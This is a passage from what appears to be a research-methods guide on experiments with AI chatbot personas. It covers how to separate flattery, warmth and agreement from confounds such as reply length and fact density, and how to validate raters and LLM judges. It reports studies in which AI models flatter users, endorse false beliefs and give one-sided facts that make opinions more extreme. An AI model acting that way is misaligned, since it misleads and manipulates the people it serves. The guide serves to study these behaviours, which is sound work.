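To decide whether a feature is part of the trait or a confound, the team can ask whether it could build the same trait without that feature. Flattery requires a few extra words for the compliment, but it doesn't require 600. The answer also depends on what the study claims. Facts are an obvious way for an AI to persuade people, but if a warm chatbot offers more facts than the chatbot it is compared with, the extra facts are a confound in a study of warmth.

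### Length

It is hard to guess whether a persona will make replies longer or shorter. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, while a prompt that asks for praise may add sentences. A team should count words both per reply and per conversation, because a chatbot with short replies may still write more in total if people keep talking to it.

In *Just the Facts*, cutting an AI's replies by about half did little or no harm to its ability to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. The standard version wrote 1,226 words per conversation, and belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Another version, told to be as short as possible while still persuasive, wrote 588 words, and belief fell by 13.8 points. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the short version did better by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better.

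Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI changed attitudes by 4.2 points less when they restricted it to the length and speed of human messages. Fewer turns don't explain the difference, since the number of turns barely changed (6.4 compared with 6.5). But the restricted AI also made fewer claims, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length, speed and facts.

In both studies, the shorter texts contained more factual claims per 100 words. The rate rose from 2.1 to 3.0 in *Just the Facts* and from roughly 1.9 to 3.4 in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Limiting the word count therefore changes the density of claims as well as the length.

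A team can hold length constant in several ways:

- **A cap or target.** Both prompts ask for replies of 60 to 80 words. A maximum alone isn't enough, because one chatbot may average 75 words and the other 40.
- **Matched rewrites.** Another language model rewrites every draft, in both conditions, to the same length before the participant sees it.
- **Shared content.** One model drafts a plain reply. In the flattering condition, a second step adds a sentence of praise, and in the plain condition it adds a neutral sentence of the same length, such as a summary of what the user said.
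- **A factorial design.** The team builds all four chatbots in the table above and assigns people to them at random.

The third method relies on separating what a text says from how it says it. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) makes this distinction for university course descriptions, where an instructor can change the style but not the subject or the prerequisites. In a live chat, drafts can be matched in content only one turn at a time, because once a participant responds to the praise, the next draft is a reply to a different conversation.

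The factorial design measures the effect of praise about as precisely as a simple two-chatbot experiment would. With 1,000 people split equally among four chatbots, the team still compares 500 who received praise with 500 who didn't, so the margin of error stays at about 2 points. It doubles to about 4 points only when the team tests whether praise works differently in long and short replies.

### Fluency

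Some ways of building a persona make a model write less smoothly. If people then find it less convincing, the cause may be the clumsy writing rather than the persona. This risk is most obvious with steering, which is why Kirk and colleagues measured coherence at each steering strength before choosing the range to use.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered three models at early, middle and late layers and had a language model rate the resulting texts from 0 to 3 for coherence and fluency. In all three models, the trait responded best to steering at the middle layers, where the average ratings were also lowest. The differences were small (for example, 2.29 at the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.54 at the late layers), but a team that picks the layer with the strongest trait may get slightly less coherent or fluent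 text.

As with refusals, the team can't simply drop the participants who received garbled replies. Instead, the software can score each reply for fluency before sending it and generate another if the score is too low. To disrupt the comparison chatbot to a similar degree, the team could steer it by the same amount in a direction unrelated to the trait, then check that the two chatbots' fluency ratings match.

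### Reply speed

Longer replies take longer to write. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) measured this in logs from WildChat, a chatbot service running on OpenAI's models. The median reply took 6 seconds, and one in twenty took 43 seconds or more. For the same model in the same month, the time a reply took rose roughly with its length to the power 0.61, so a reply two and a half times as long takes about 75% longer. The method of building a persona also affects the wait, because software that generates and scores a dozen candidate replies needs more time than software that sends the first one.

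People don't always mind waiting for a response. Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly varied the delay before the first word appeared. People who waited 2 seconds rated the model's answers less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, although long waits sometimes led to frustration or doubts about reliability. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), by contrast, delays reduced trust in computer-generated characters, and most people said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. A team therefore can't predict whether a delay will bias results for or against a slower persona.

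Speed is easier to control than the other features. The software can hold each finished reply and release it after a delay drawn from the same distribution in both conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly set the delays of their restricted AI to match human debaters. If replies appear word by word at a fixed typing speed, longer ones finish later, so the team has to choose whether to equalize the wait for the first word or the last.

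### Information density

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used GPT-4o to pick out every fact-checkable claim in more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's counts at 0.87.

Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Across the eight prompting strategies, the correlation between the average number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

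Suppose a warm chatbot makes five more claims per conversation than the comparison chatbot. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add 1.5 points, or between about 1.2 and 1.9 using the ends of the interval. If the warm chatbot changed attitudes by 3 points more, half of that difference might come from the extra claims rather than from warmth.

The team shouldn't simply subtract 1.5 points, because the slope doesn't prove that extra claims cause extra persuasion. The researchers randomized the prompts, and each prompt changed many things at once. The information prompt made some models less accurate and may also have changed their tone and the structure of their arguments. The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight prompts, and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

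The slope also leaves most of the Llama models' gain in persuasion in the same study unexplained. The reward model added 1.15 claims to their conversations and raised persuasion by 2.32 points, but at that slope the added claims would account for only about 0.35 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues later found a similar pattern across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The researchers say they can't tell why from their data. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person, or people might see many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

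*Just the Facts* offers a partial test. Its AI made 17.7 claims per conversation in the short version and 26.2 in the standard version. At 0.30 points per claim, the missing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, but the interval for the short version rules out a reduction of more than 1.5. Conspiracy beliefs may respond differently from policy opinions, so the slope could still be right where the researchers measured it. But a team can't assume it holds for a new topic.

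Removing the facts altogether weakened persuasion much more. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This is stronger evidence that facts matter, because the researchers assigned people to that version at random. But the AI also told far more stories and appealed more to harm and empathy in that version, so some of the loss may reflect what replaced the evidence. Together, the results would fit a pattern in which the first few good arguments produce most of the change in belief and later ones add less.

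*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) counted pieces of information per 100 words, which measures information density separately from reply length. A persona study needs to measure both, since a chatbot can make more claims by writing longer replies or by including more claims in each sentence.

Researchers can't rely on counts from an earlier study, even if they use the same prompt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but its chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original study. The newer model is the most likely reason.

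A team can hold the density of facts constant by giving both chatbots the same list, telling each to use two facts from it per reply and no others, and counting the claims in a pilot. To measure the effect of the number of facts, it can cross that number with the persona, as in the factorial design for length.

### Why adjusting afterwards can mislead

If the team notices too late that the flattering conversations were longer, comparing long flattering conversations with long plain ones, or adding length to a regression, may bias the results. The participant helps decide how long a conversation lasts, and the persona may influence that decision.

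In a hypothetical experiment, praise has no effect on certainty, and half the participants are talkative and half are reserved. Talkative people have long conversations and end up 6 points surer with either chatbot. Reserved people end up 2 points surer with either chatbot, but they have short conversations with the plain one and long conversations with the flattering one because they enjoy the compliments.

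| | Plain chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Talkative people | Long conversation, +6 | Long conversation, +6 |
| Reserved people | Short conversation, +2 | Long conversation, +2 |
| Everyone | +4 | +4 |
| Long conversations only | +6 | +4 |

The simple comparison gives the right answer, an effect of zero. Comparing only long conversations gives −2 points, which wrongly suggests that flattery makes people doubt themselves. This error, called post-treatment bias, arises because the restriction to long conversations undoes the random assignment, so talkative people are compared with a mixture of talkative and reserved people.

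A persona can also change what the AI says by changing how users behave. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, so those who stopped early would have read fewer claims. This is a good reason to calculate the slope from the averages for each randomly assigned prompt, as the researchers did, rather than from individual conversations. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* found that AI systems gave polite, engaged users more information per word than they gave impolite users. A warm chatbot that makes people more polite could therefore give denser answers, even if its prompt contains no instructions about facts.

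Hackenburg and colleagues partly rely on this kind of adjustment to explain the AI's lead over humans. After they accounted for the number of claims in each conversation, the AI's advantage was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that facts explain the lead, but the participants' replies helped determine how many claims each persuader made. The restricted AI provides better evidence because the researchers randomly chose which conversations to restrict, although the restriction changed several features at once.

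The team can safely adjust for anything fixed before the conversation, such as the first rating. If the team wants to describe what its chatbots wrote, the AI's first message is the best text to use. *Just the Facts* compared persuasion strategies using only first messages, which the AI wrote before the participant had reacted to anything it said.

### Using the model's own representation of the text

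Sometimes a team can't hold every feature constant, or doesn't know which ones matter. Imai and Nakamura propose using the activations of the model that wrote the text to adjust for features nobody has listed. Their method works as follows:

1. An open model writes texts from randomly assigned prompts, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The researchers label each text as having the intended feature (T = 1) or not (T = 0).
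3. They save the activations at the last token of each text. For Llama 3 8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers, called R.
4. A small neural network condenses R into a summary called the deconfounder, and uses it to predict each text's outcome with the feature (μ₁) and without it (μ₀).
5. A second model uses the deconfounder to estimate π, the probability that the text has the feature.
6. The estimated effect is the average, over all texts, of

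μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π)

The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct for errors in the predictions. If a text with the feature received a rating of 70, with μ₁ = 66, μ₀ = 61 and π = 0.8, it contributes 5 + 4/0.8 = 10 points to the average.

The researchers can't adjust for R directly because R determines the whole text, including whether it has the intended feature (T). Two texts with the same R would never differ in T, so there would be nothing to compare. The condensed summary avoids this problem only if the intended feature and the other features are separable, meaning that either could change without the other. When Imai and Nakamura simulated a case with heavily overlapping features, every method they tried performed poorly, including their own. Values of π close to 0 or 1 are a warning sign, as is an estimate that changes after somebody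 rewrites the texts to alter only the intended feature and collects new ratings.

In the invented study, separating the effects of flattery and length requires some short flattering conversations and some long plain ones. If every flattering conversation has about 1,000 words and every plain one about 400, no statistical method can supply the missing combinations.

Imai and Nakamura also applied the method to real ratings of politicians' biographies. They estimated that a military background raised a candidate's rating by 4.9 points out of 100 (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave −4.3 and +45.7 on the same data, so the result can depend heavily on how the adjustment is done. Nobody knows the true effect, but 45.7 points is implausible, and the new method was the most accurate in simulations where the features were separable and the true effect was known.

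The method suits single texts better than live chats, because in a chat the activations also reflect what the participant has written. Wibisono and Wang report that Nakamura and Imai have extended it to sequences of treatments. A team could also replace the conversation with one message, but the treatment would be less realistic and its effect weaker. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. The gap was larger in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, depending on the model.

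### Steering one feature and cleaning the controls

Feldman and colleagues try to change fewer features in the first place. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick one feature, strengthen it by different amounts while the model writes, and measure how strongly it appears in each text. They then compare the fifth of texts where the feature is strongest with the fifth where it is weakest.

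Steering still changes things other than the intended feature, so the researchers adjust for them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize each text. But an embedding also contains information about whether the text has the intended feature, so adjusting for it causes the same problem as adjusting for R. To address this, the researchers use residualization. They predict each number in the embedding from the feature, then keep only the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

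They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the difference in other features that remains between the two groups after adjustment, and L is the most the outcome can change per unit of that difference. In the length example, each 100 words add 0.5 points, so L = 0.5 when δ is measured in hundreds of words. If a gap of 600 words remains, δ = 6 and the bias could be as large as 6 points, so the bound is too loose to be useful to a team studying a 3-point effect. If the team has matched the replies to within 20 words, δ = 0.2 and the bias is at most 0.2 points.

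Residualization may not close such a gap. If flattering texts average 600 more words, subtracting what flattery predicts removes that difference from the control variables. The residuals then have the same average in both groups, so adjusting for them can't remove the effect of the extra words.

Feldman and colleagues tested residualization on more than 600,000 generated texts, using simulated outcomes with a true effect of 5. They report much smaller errors with it than with full embeddings. But they generated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings, the same controls the method uses, so the test favoured residualization. They did not test the method on ratings from people.

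### Searching transcripts for differences nobody planned

A team can also look for unexpected differences before deciding what to control. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) propose a procedure for comparing two groups of texts in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*. Researchers give a language model half the transcripts, labelled by condition, and have it predict the condition of the rest. To test whether its accuracy could be due to chance, they shuffle the true labels many times and score the same predictions against each shuffled set. If none of 999 shuffles gives a score as good as the real one, the p-value is 1/1,000.

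The model next generates themes that distinguish the groups, still using only the first half of the transcripts. People score the other half for those themes without seeing the labels. Modarressi and colleagues insist on human scorers because a model might describe one group of texts as being about cars when they are about boats.

If one chatbot is supposed to flatter people, a model should be able to guess the condition from the text, so it is more useful to measure how much of its accuracy comes from the flattery. Suppose random guessing is right 50% of the time, a model using only praise scores is right 80%, and one using the full text is right 95%. Praise then accounts for 30 of the 45 points above chance, or about two-thirds, and the chatbots also differ in some other way. The models should use only the AI's messages, because participants will write differently if the persona affects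 them.

This procedure finds differences but doesn't show which of them affect the outcome. Modarressi and colleagues demonstrated it on academic abstracts, not on an experiment. Wibisono and Wang's method instead searches for the feature of a text that has the largest effect on the outcome. If a pilot showed that this feature was something other than the praise, the team could rewrite its prompts before the main study.

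## How can warmth be separated from agreement and flattery?

A team studying flattery will easily recognize longer replies as a confound. Warmth and agreement are harder to separate from flattery, because a flattering chatbot is usually also friendly and usually takes the user's side.

### One message, five replies

Suppose a participant in the invented study writes that a friend cancelled their holiday the night before. He says he called her selfish and was right to do so. Each reply below mainly shows one property.

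| Property | What the chatbot does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Uses language that suggests friendliness and good intent | "I'm glad you told me. Let's go through it together." |
| Agreement | Takes the user's position | "Yes, you were right to say that." |
| Validation | Treats the user's feelings as understandable | "Anyone would feel let down after that." |
| Flattery | Praises the user | "You're an excellent judge of people." |
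| One-sided information | Gives only the facts that favour the user | "She gave you less than a day's notice, and you may lose your deposit." |

A reply can have some of these properties without the others. "I can hear how much this trip meant to you, but I think 'selfish' was unfair" is warm and validating but disagrees with the user. The one-sided reply in the table contains no opinion and may be entirely true, but it leaves out any reason the friend had for cancelling. Flattery needn't be false either. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes it as amplifying partial truths or playing down shortcomings, so an accuracy test could miss it.

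Researchers often call several of these behaviours "sycophancy". In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject. Of these, 44 covered models openly endorsing a user's factual error, while only 12 covered open praise. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21. Subtly favouring the user's position, such as by presenting information selectively, scored about the same as open agreement.

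Different definitions of sycophancy can produce opposite results. According to Ye and colleagues, Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures validation and framing in personal advice. A team should therefore say which property it varied.

### Why the properties move together

The sentence that Conlon and Schwardmann added to their adviser's prompt made the adviser's arguments one-sided. It also made the adviser more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks, so their experiment measures the combined effect of these changes.

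One likely cause of the link between warmth and agreement is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people may reward both kindness and agreement. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts thought such training was the main cause of sycophancy. Another possibility is that a model told to play a friendly character also takes on that character's dislike of conflict.

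In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested the second idea on 13 open-weight models. They wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had each model rate every persona on a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire. Each model then responded to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement, both in every persona and without one. Software scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

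In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more. The correlation ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, it was −0.48. The questionnaire counts a preference for avoiding conflict as part of agreeableness, which builds in some of the link and makes the result weaker evidence about the effect of friendly wording alone.

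In the same nine models, however, the average persona agreed with users less than the default model did. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score was 0.36 by default and averaged 0.05 across personas, with 99.3% of personas scoring below the default. With that model, a warm persona would probably agree more than a cold one but less than the default. The scoring relied on keywords, so it may have missed agreement phrased in a character's own style, which would exaggerate the drop.

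Fine-tuning and steering can also increase agreement and flattery along with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models affirmed more false beliefs, and Kirk and colleagues' model became more sycophantic as they steered it towards relationship-seeking. Shi and colleagues found that rewarding a model for empathy during training weakened its factual recall and honesty.

Agreement and praise seem easier to separate. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed separate steering vectors for praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims. In Qwen3-30B, the praise vector had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement vectors at every layer. The two agreement vectors were almost identical in the early layers (0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Steering towards praise made the model praise users more but barely changed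 how often it agreed with them.

Most of these tests used simple sums and facts with a sentence of praise added, although Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the behaviours also stayed separate in freer conversations. Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully separate warmth from sycophancy. The invented team may therefore find it easier to add praise without agreement than warmth without agreement.

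### Crossing friendliness with agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied friendliness and agreement independently. They randomly assigned people to discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o, and analysed data from 224 participants. All four versions opened with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. The agreeing versions then gave only arguments for that opinion, while the balanced versions kept giving both sides. The friendly versions used a warm tone and praised the user, and the neutral versions used a professional tone and avoided praise. The chats lasted 5.8 minutes on average.

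Afterwards, participants rated how far the agent's replies had felt artificial, insincere or designed to please. These are the average authenticity scores on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more authentic.

| | Agrees with the user | Stays balanced | Effect of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

Agreeing with people made the friendly agent seem less authentic but the neutral agent more authentic. One person compared the friendly, agreeing agent to a "yes man". Another, whose agent agreed in a neutral tone, thought he had persuaded it with good points. Sun and Wang suggest that people see friendliness or agreement alone as genuine, but suspect a strategy when an agent shows both.

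The difference between the two effects, called the interaction, is −0.86 points. Its 95% margin of error, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 0.79, so the interval barely excludes zero. Neither effect clearly differs from zero by itself, since each has a margin of nearly 0.6. The evidence that friendliness changes the effect of agreement is stronger than the evidence for either effect, but all of it comes from one topic and about 56 people per version.

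Sun and Wang report that agreement also lowered trust in the friendly agent and raised it in the neutral one. This finding comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here authenticity. The agreeing agents also provoked less irritation and fault-finding, which was associated with greater trust. For the friendly agent, this works against the loss of trust through authenticity, so an overall loss is less certain than the reported finding suggests.

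The prompts didn't separate the properties completely either. The friendly prompt gave "You're absolutely right!" as an example of praise, so even the friendly agent meant to stay balanced was instructed to voice agreement. The agreeing prompts also combined agreement with one-sided information.

### What a study of one trait would find

Suppose different teams each ran a version of this experiment and obtained these averages. A team that varied agreement in a friendly chatbot would report that agreement makes an AI seem fake. A team that used a neutral chatbot would report the opposite. A third team might assign half its participants to each tone but ignore tone in the analysis. It would find an effect of −0.05 points and might conclude that people don't care whether an AI agrees with them.

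The fourth team compares a friendly, agreeing chatbot with a neutral, balanced one and attributes the difference to sycophancy. That difference is −0.16 points, which hides two larger effects.

Making the agreeing agent friendlier lowered its authenticity score by 0.54 points, while making the balanced agent friendlier raised its score by 0.32. A team that varies only friendliness or only agreement should therefore report the level of the other trait and limit its claim to that level.

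### Separating facts from validation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. Participants rated their position and certainty before and after a short chat.

| Experiment | People | Models and topics | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | GPT-4o; gun control | Default, sycophantic, disagreeable, or a chat about dogs and cats |
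| 2 | 1,019 | GPT-5; abortion, immigration, healthcare | As in the first |
| 3 | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Sycophantic or disagreeable, each with or without facts, and a control |

The group sizes and conditions come from *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). The sycophantic prompt told the model to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, and the disagreeable prompt told it to question that perspective. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The default GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence, and they considered the chatbot unbiased.

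The third experiment separated two parts of this treatment, one-sided facts and validation. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Rathje and colleagues detected no difference in extremity when the chatbots only validated or disagreed. They conclude that one-sided facts drove extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment.

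This is direct evidence that the parts of sycophancy can have different effects, because the researchers randomized whether the chatbot gave facts. The evidence is clearer on validation without facts than on facts without validation, since the sycophantic chatbot used its facts to affirm the user. An AI that listed the same facts in a dry tone might have had a weaker effect, or a stronger one if people found it more authentic. The result fits a finding by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, that whether the wording was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how people judged their own fault in a conflict.

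People don't always enjoy an AI more when it validates them more. Participants enjoyed Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic adviser less than the ordinary one and found it less useful. This conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' finding, perhaps because they compared sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary adviser already agreed with people a good deal.

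### How far separation can go

Warmth is easiest to separate from agreement and flattery in single replies. *FIGS* (2026) describes 50 "warm pairs" of replies. Both replies in a pair have the same friendly opening and reasoning, but one ends with the conclusion the evidence supports and the other ends by endorsing the user's view. This varies agreement while holding warmth constant, but the endorsing reply may read oddly if its reasoning supports a different conclusion.

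Testing every combination of the five properties in the table, each present or absent, would require 2⁵ = 32 chatbots. Every participant would still help estimate every property's effect, because each property would split the whole sample in half, as in the factorial design for length. A team could use a well-chosen set of 16 chatbots to estimate each property's effect and all the interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more properties are negligible.

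Some combinations make no sense, though. A chatbot can't easily tell the user that he was right while giving only facts that suggest he was wrong. Others are possible but strange, such as a chatbot that coldly answers "Correct" to everything. If that puts people off, the cause may be its oddness, which is a new confound. Sun and Wang's neutral, agreeing agent didn't have this problem, as it received the highest authenticity score of the four. But it was professional rather than cold, and the researchers deliberately left out hostile agents.

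Even when a chatbot's warmth and agreement are varied separately, participants may not perceive them separately. Someone who hears "you were right" may conclude that the chatbot is friendly. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a similar overlap, in which people who considered a chatbot personalized also considered it warm. Sun and Wang's friendliness scale included "affirmative" and "encouraging", and an agent could score higher on both by agreeing. Their friendly agents averaged 4.97 on the scale and their neutral agents 4.81. Given the published standard errors, that gap is too small to produce the reported p-value of 0.012, so one of the figures is probably wrong. If the averages are right, participants barely noticed the difference in tone.

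If agreement makes a chatbot seem warmer, that is part of how agreement affects people. The team can still estimate the effect of more agreement while keeping the chatbot's friendly wording the same. It shouldn't adjust that estimate for how warm people found the chatbot, because doing so would reintroduce post-treatment bias.

### Studying traits in their usual combinations

Some combinations of traits are so artificial that a team might prefer to study the ones found in real products. People who use a friendly, agreeable chatbot encounter both traits at once, so the effect of flattery in a cold chatbot may not matter to them in practice. Sun and Wang use this argument to defend their neutral agent, which was both more formal and less complimentary. They say that commercial chatbots tend to combine an informal tone with compliments.

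This approach can show that a product harms people, but not what its designer should change. If Rathje and colleagues are right, a company that removed the compliments and kept the one-sided facts would have a less enjoyable chatbot that still made opinions more extreme.

A team can answer both questions by testing the product's usual combination, then removing each property separately, and then removing both. In Sun and Wang's averages, the friendly, agreeing agent scored 3.55 for authenticity. Removing only the friendliness raised the score by 0.54 points, and removing only the agreement raised it by 0.48. Removing both raised it by only 0.16, although a designer who had tested each change separately would expect a gain of about one point.

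## How do researchers check that participants met the intended persona?

Sun and Wang instructed two of their four agents to be friendly and praise people, but participants rated those agents barely friendlier than the neutral ones. The agents may have ignored the instruction, or they may have followed it without people noticing. Researchers can't tell which happened from participants' ratings alone, so they also have to examine what the agents wrote.

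### Transcripts, outside raters and participants

In the invented study, the team could check for flattery in three ways.

| What the team checks | How | Claim that needs the check |
|---|---|---|
| What the model said | Count the compliments in each transcript | "The chatbot behaved as its condition required" |
| What outside raters see | Have people who don't know the condition rate how flattering each transcript is | "This behaviour is what people mean by flattery" |
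| What participants noticed | Ask participants how much the chatbot praised them | "People became surer because they felt praised" |

Every persona study needs to check what the model said, because otherwise researchers can't interpret a weak result. They also need outside raters when the trait is too broad to measure by counting. For example, a chatbot might compliment the user in every reply and still seem sarcastic. Participants' own impressions matter most when the study's explanation depends on them. Flattery may work on people who never notice it, so researchers can show that it affected participants without showing that they noticed it.

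Conlon and Schwardmann counted their adviser's arguments and found that the extra sentence in the prompt raised its tilt towards arguments supporting the user's leaning from 29 to 59 percentage points. They also checked each task separately. The share of supporting arguments rose significantly in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the other five, the instruction may have had little effect on the arguments, which an overall average would have hidden.

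A successful check on flattery doesn't rule out changes in other traits, so the team should score the same transcripts for everything it meant to hold constant, such as length, agreement, warmth and the number of facts.

The team should decide in advance how large a difference in those traits it can tolerate, then score enough transcripts to show that the whole 95% confidence interval falls within that limit. Finding no significant difference is not enough. Suppose raters score 100 transcripts from each chatbot for warmth on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.28 points. An observed difference of 0.2 would not be significant, yet the true difference could be nearly 0.5. With 400 transcripts per chatbot, the margin shrinks to 0.14.

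### Building a scale for sycophancy

Outside raters need questions that capture the trait. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a set to measure sycophancy in conversations with no right answer, such as those about personal or moral problems. They drew on earlier research and five dictionaries to write 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, then asked 877 people across three studies to read a conversation and rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

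The chatbots in the first study almost never disagreed with users, so the researchers could learn nothing from the statements about disagreement. For the second study, they switched to conversations in which a model had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. They tested 16 statements on these conversations and kept eight, which fell into three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree, and did not question the user's assumptions.
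- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

People rated the sycophantic chatbots 4.09 on average and the challenging ones 2.70. In the third study, which used new readers and different conversations, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. The three-part structure fitted the new data acceptably on most measures, but one measure of misfit was slightly above its usual limit.

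The scale's reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.86 in the second study and 0.83 in the third. Alpha depends on the number of statements k and the average correlation r between pairs of them:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With eight statements, an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43 between statements, so a reader who agrees with one statement tends to agree with the others. Alpha doesn't measure whether different readers give the same conversation similar scores, so a team using the scale should have several people rate each transcript and measure their agreement.

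The total score can also hide parts that relate to trust in opposite directions. Readers who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (the correlations were −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), while those who found it more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). The invented team should therefore report the three parts separately. Its flattering chatbot should score higher than the other chatbot on obsequiousness and ideally match it on agreement and excitement.

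### Can a language model do the rating?

Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against a rubric. Rehani and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate all 838 conversations on their scale. All three models gave the sycophantic chatbots much higher scores, and the researchers conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do.

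The published averages only partly support that conclusion. The table shows how many points higher each set of raters scored the sycophantic chatbots than the challenging ones.

| Raters | Whole scale | Excitement only |
|---|---|---|
| People, second study | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| People, third study | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI's model | 2.29 | 2.16 |
| Anthropic's model | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| Google's model | 2.04 | 1.85 |

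People rated the sycophantic chatbots as slightly more excited, while the difference in the models' ratings was about five times as large. The models may have detected that a chatbot was sycophantic and then raised its score on every statement. People read only a small selection of the conversations, which may explain some of the gap. But a team that used one of these models to check whether excitement stayed constant could be badly misled.

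Telling two extreme chatbots apart is therefore a weak test of a judge. A fuller validation would go as follows:

1. At least two people score a sample of transcripts from every condition, without knowing which condition each came from.
2. The team measures how well these people agree with one another, which gives a standard for the judge.
3. The judge scores the same transcripts using the same rubric, and the team compares its scores with the people's.
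4. The team repeats the comparison within each condition. A judge that merely recognizes which chatbot wrote the text will do well on the pooled sample and badly here.
5. The team fixes the judge's version and instructions before scoring the rest.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, research assistants' ratings correlated strongly with the language model's, both across and within tasks and treatments.

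For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a chatbot complied with its instructions, simple agreement can be deceptive. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) agrees with human coders 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, which implies that chance alone would produce about 53% agreement. People agree with one another about as well. But if a chatbot complies in 97% of conversations, a judge that approves every conversation will agree with people 97% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The validation sample should therefore contain many failures, even if they are rare in the experiment.

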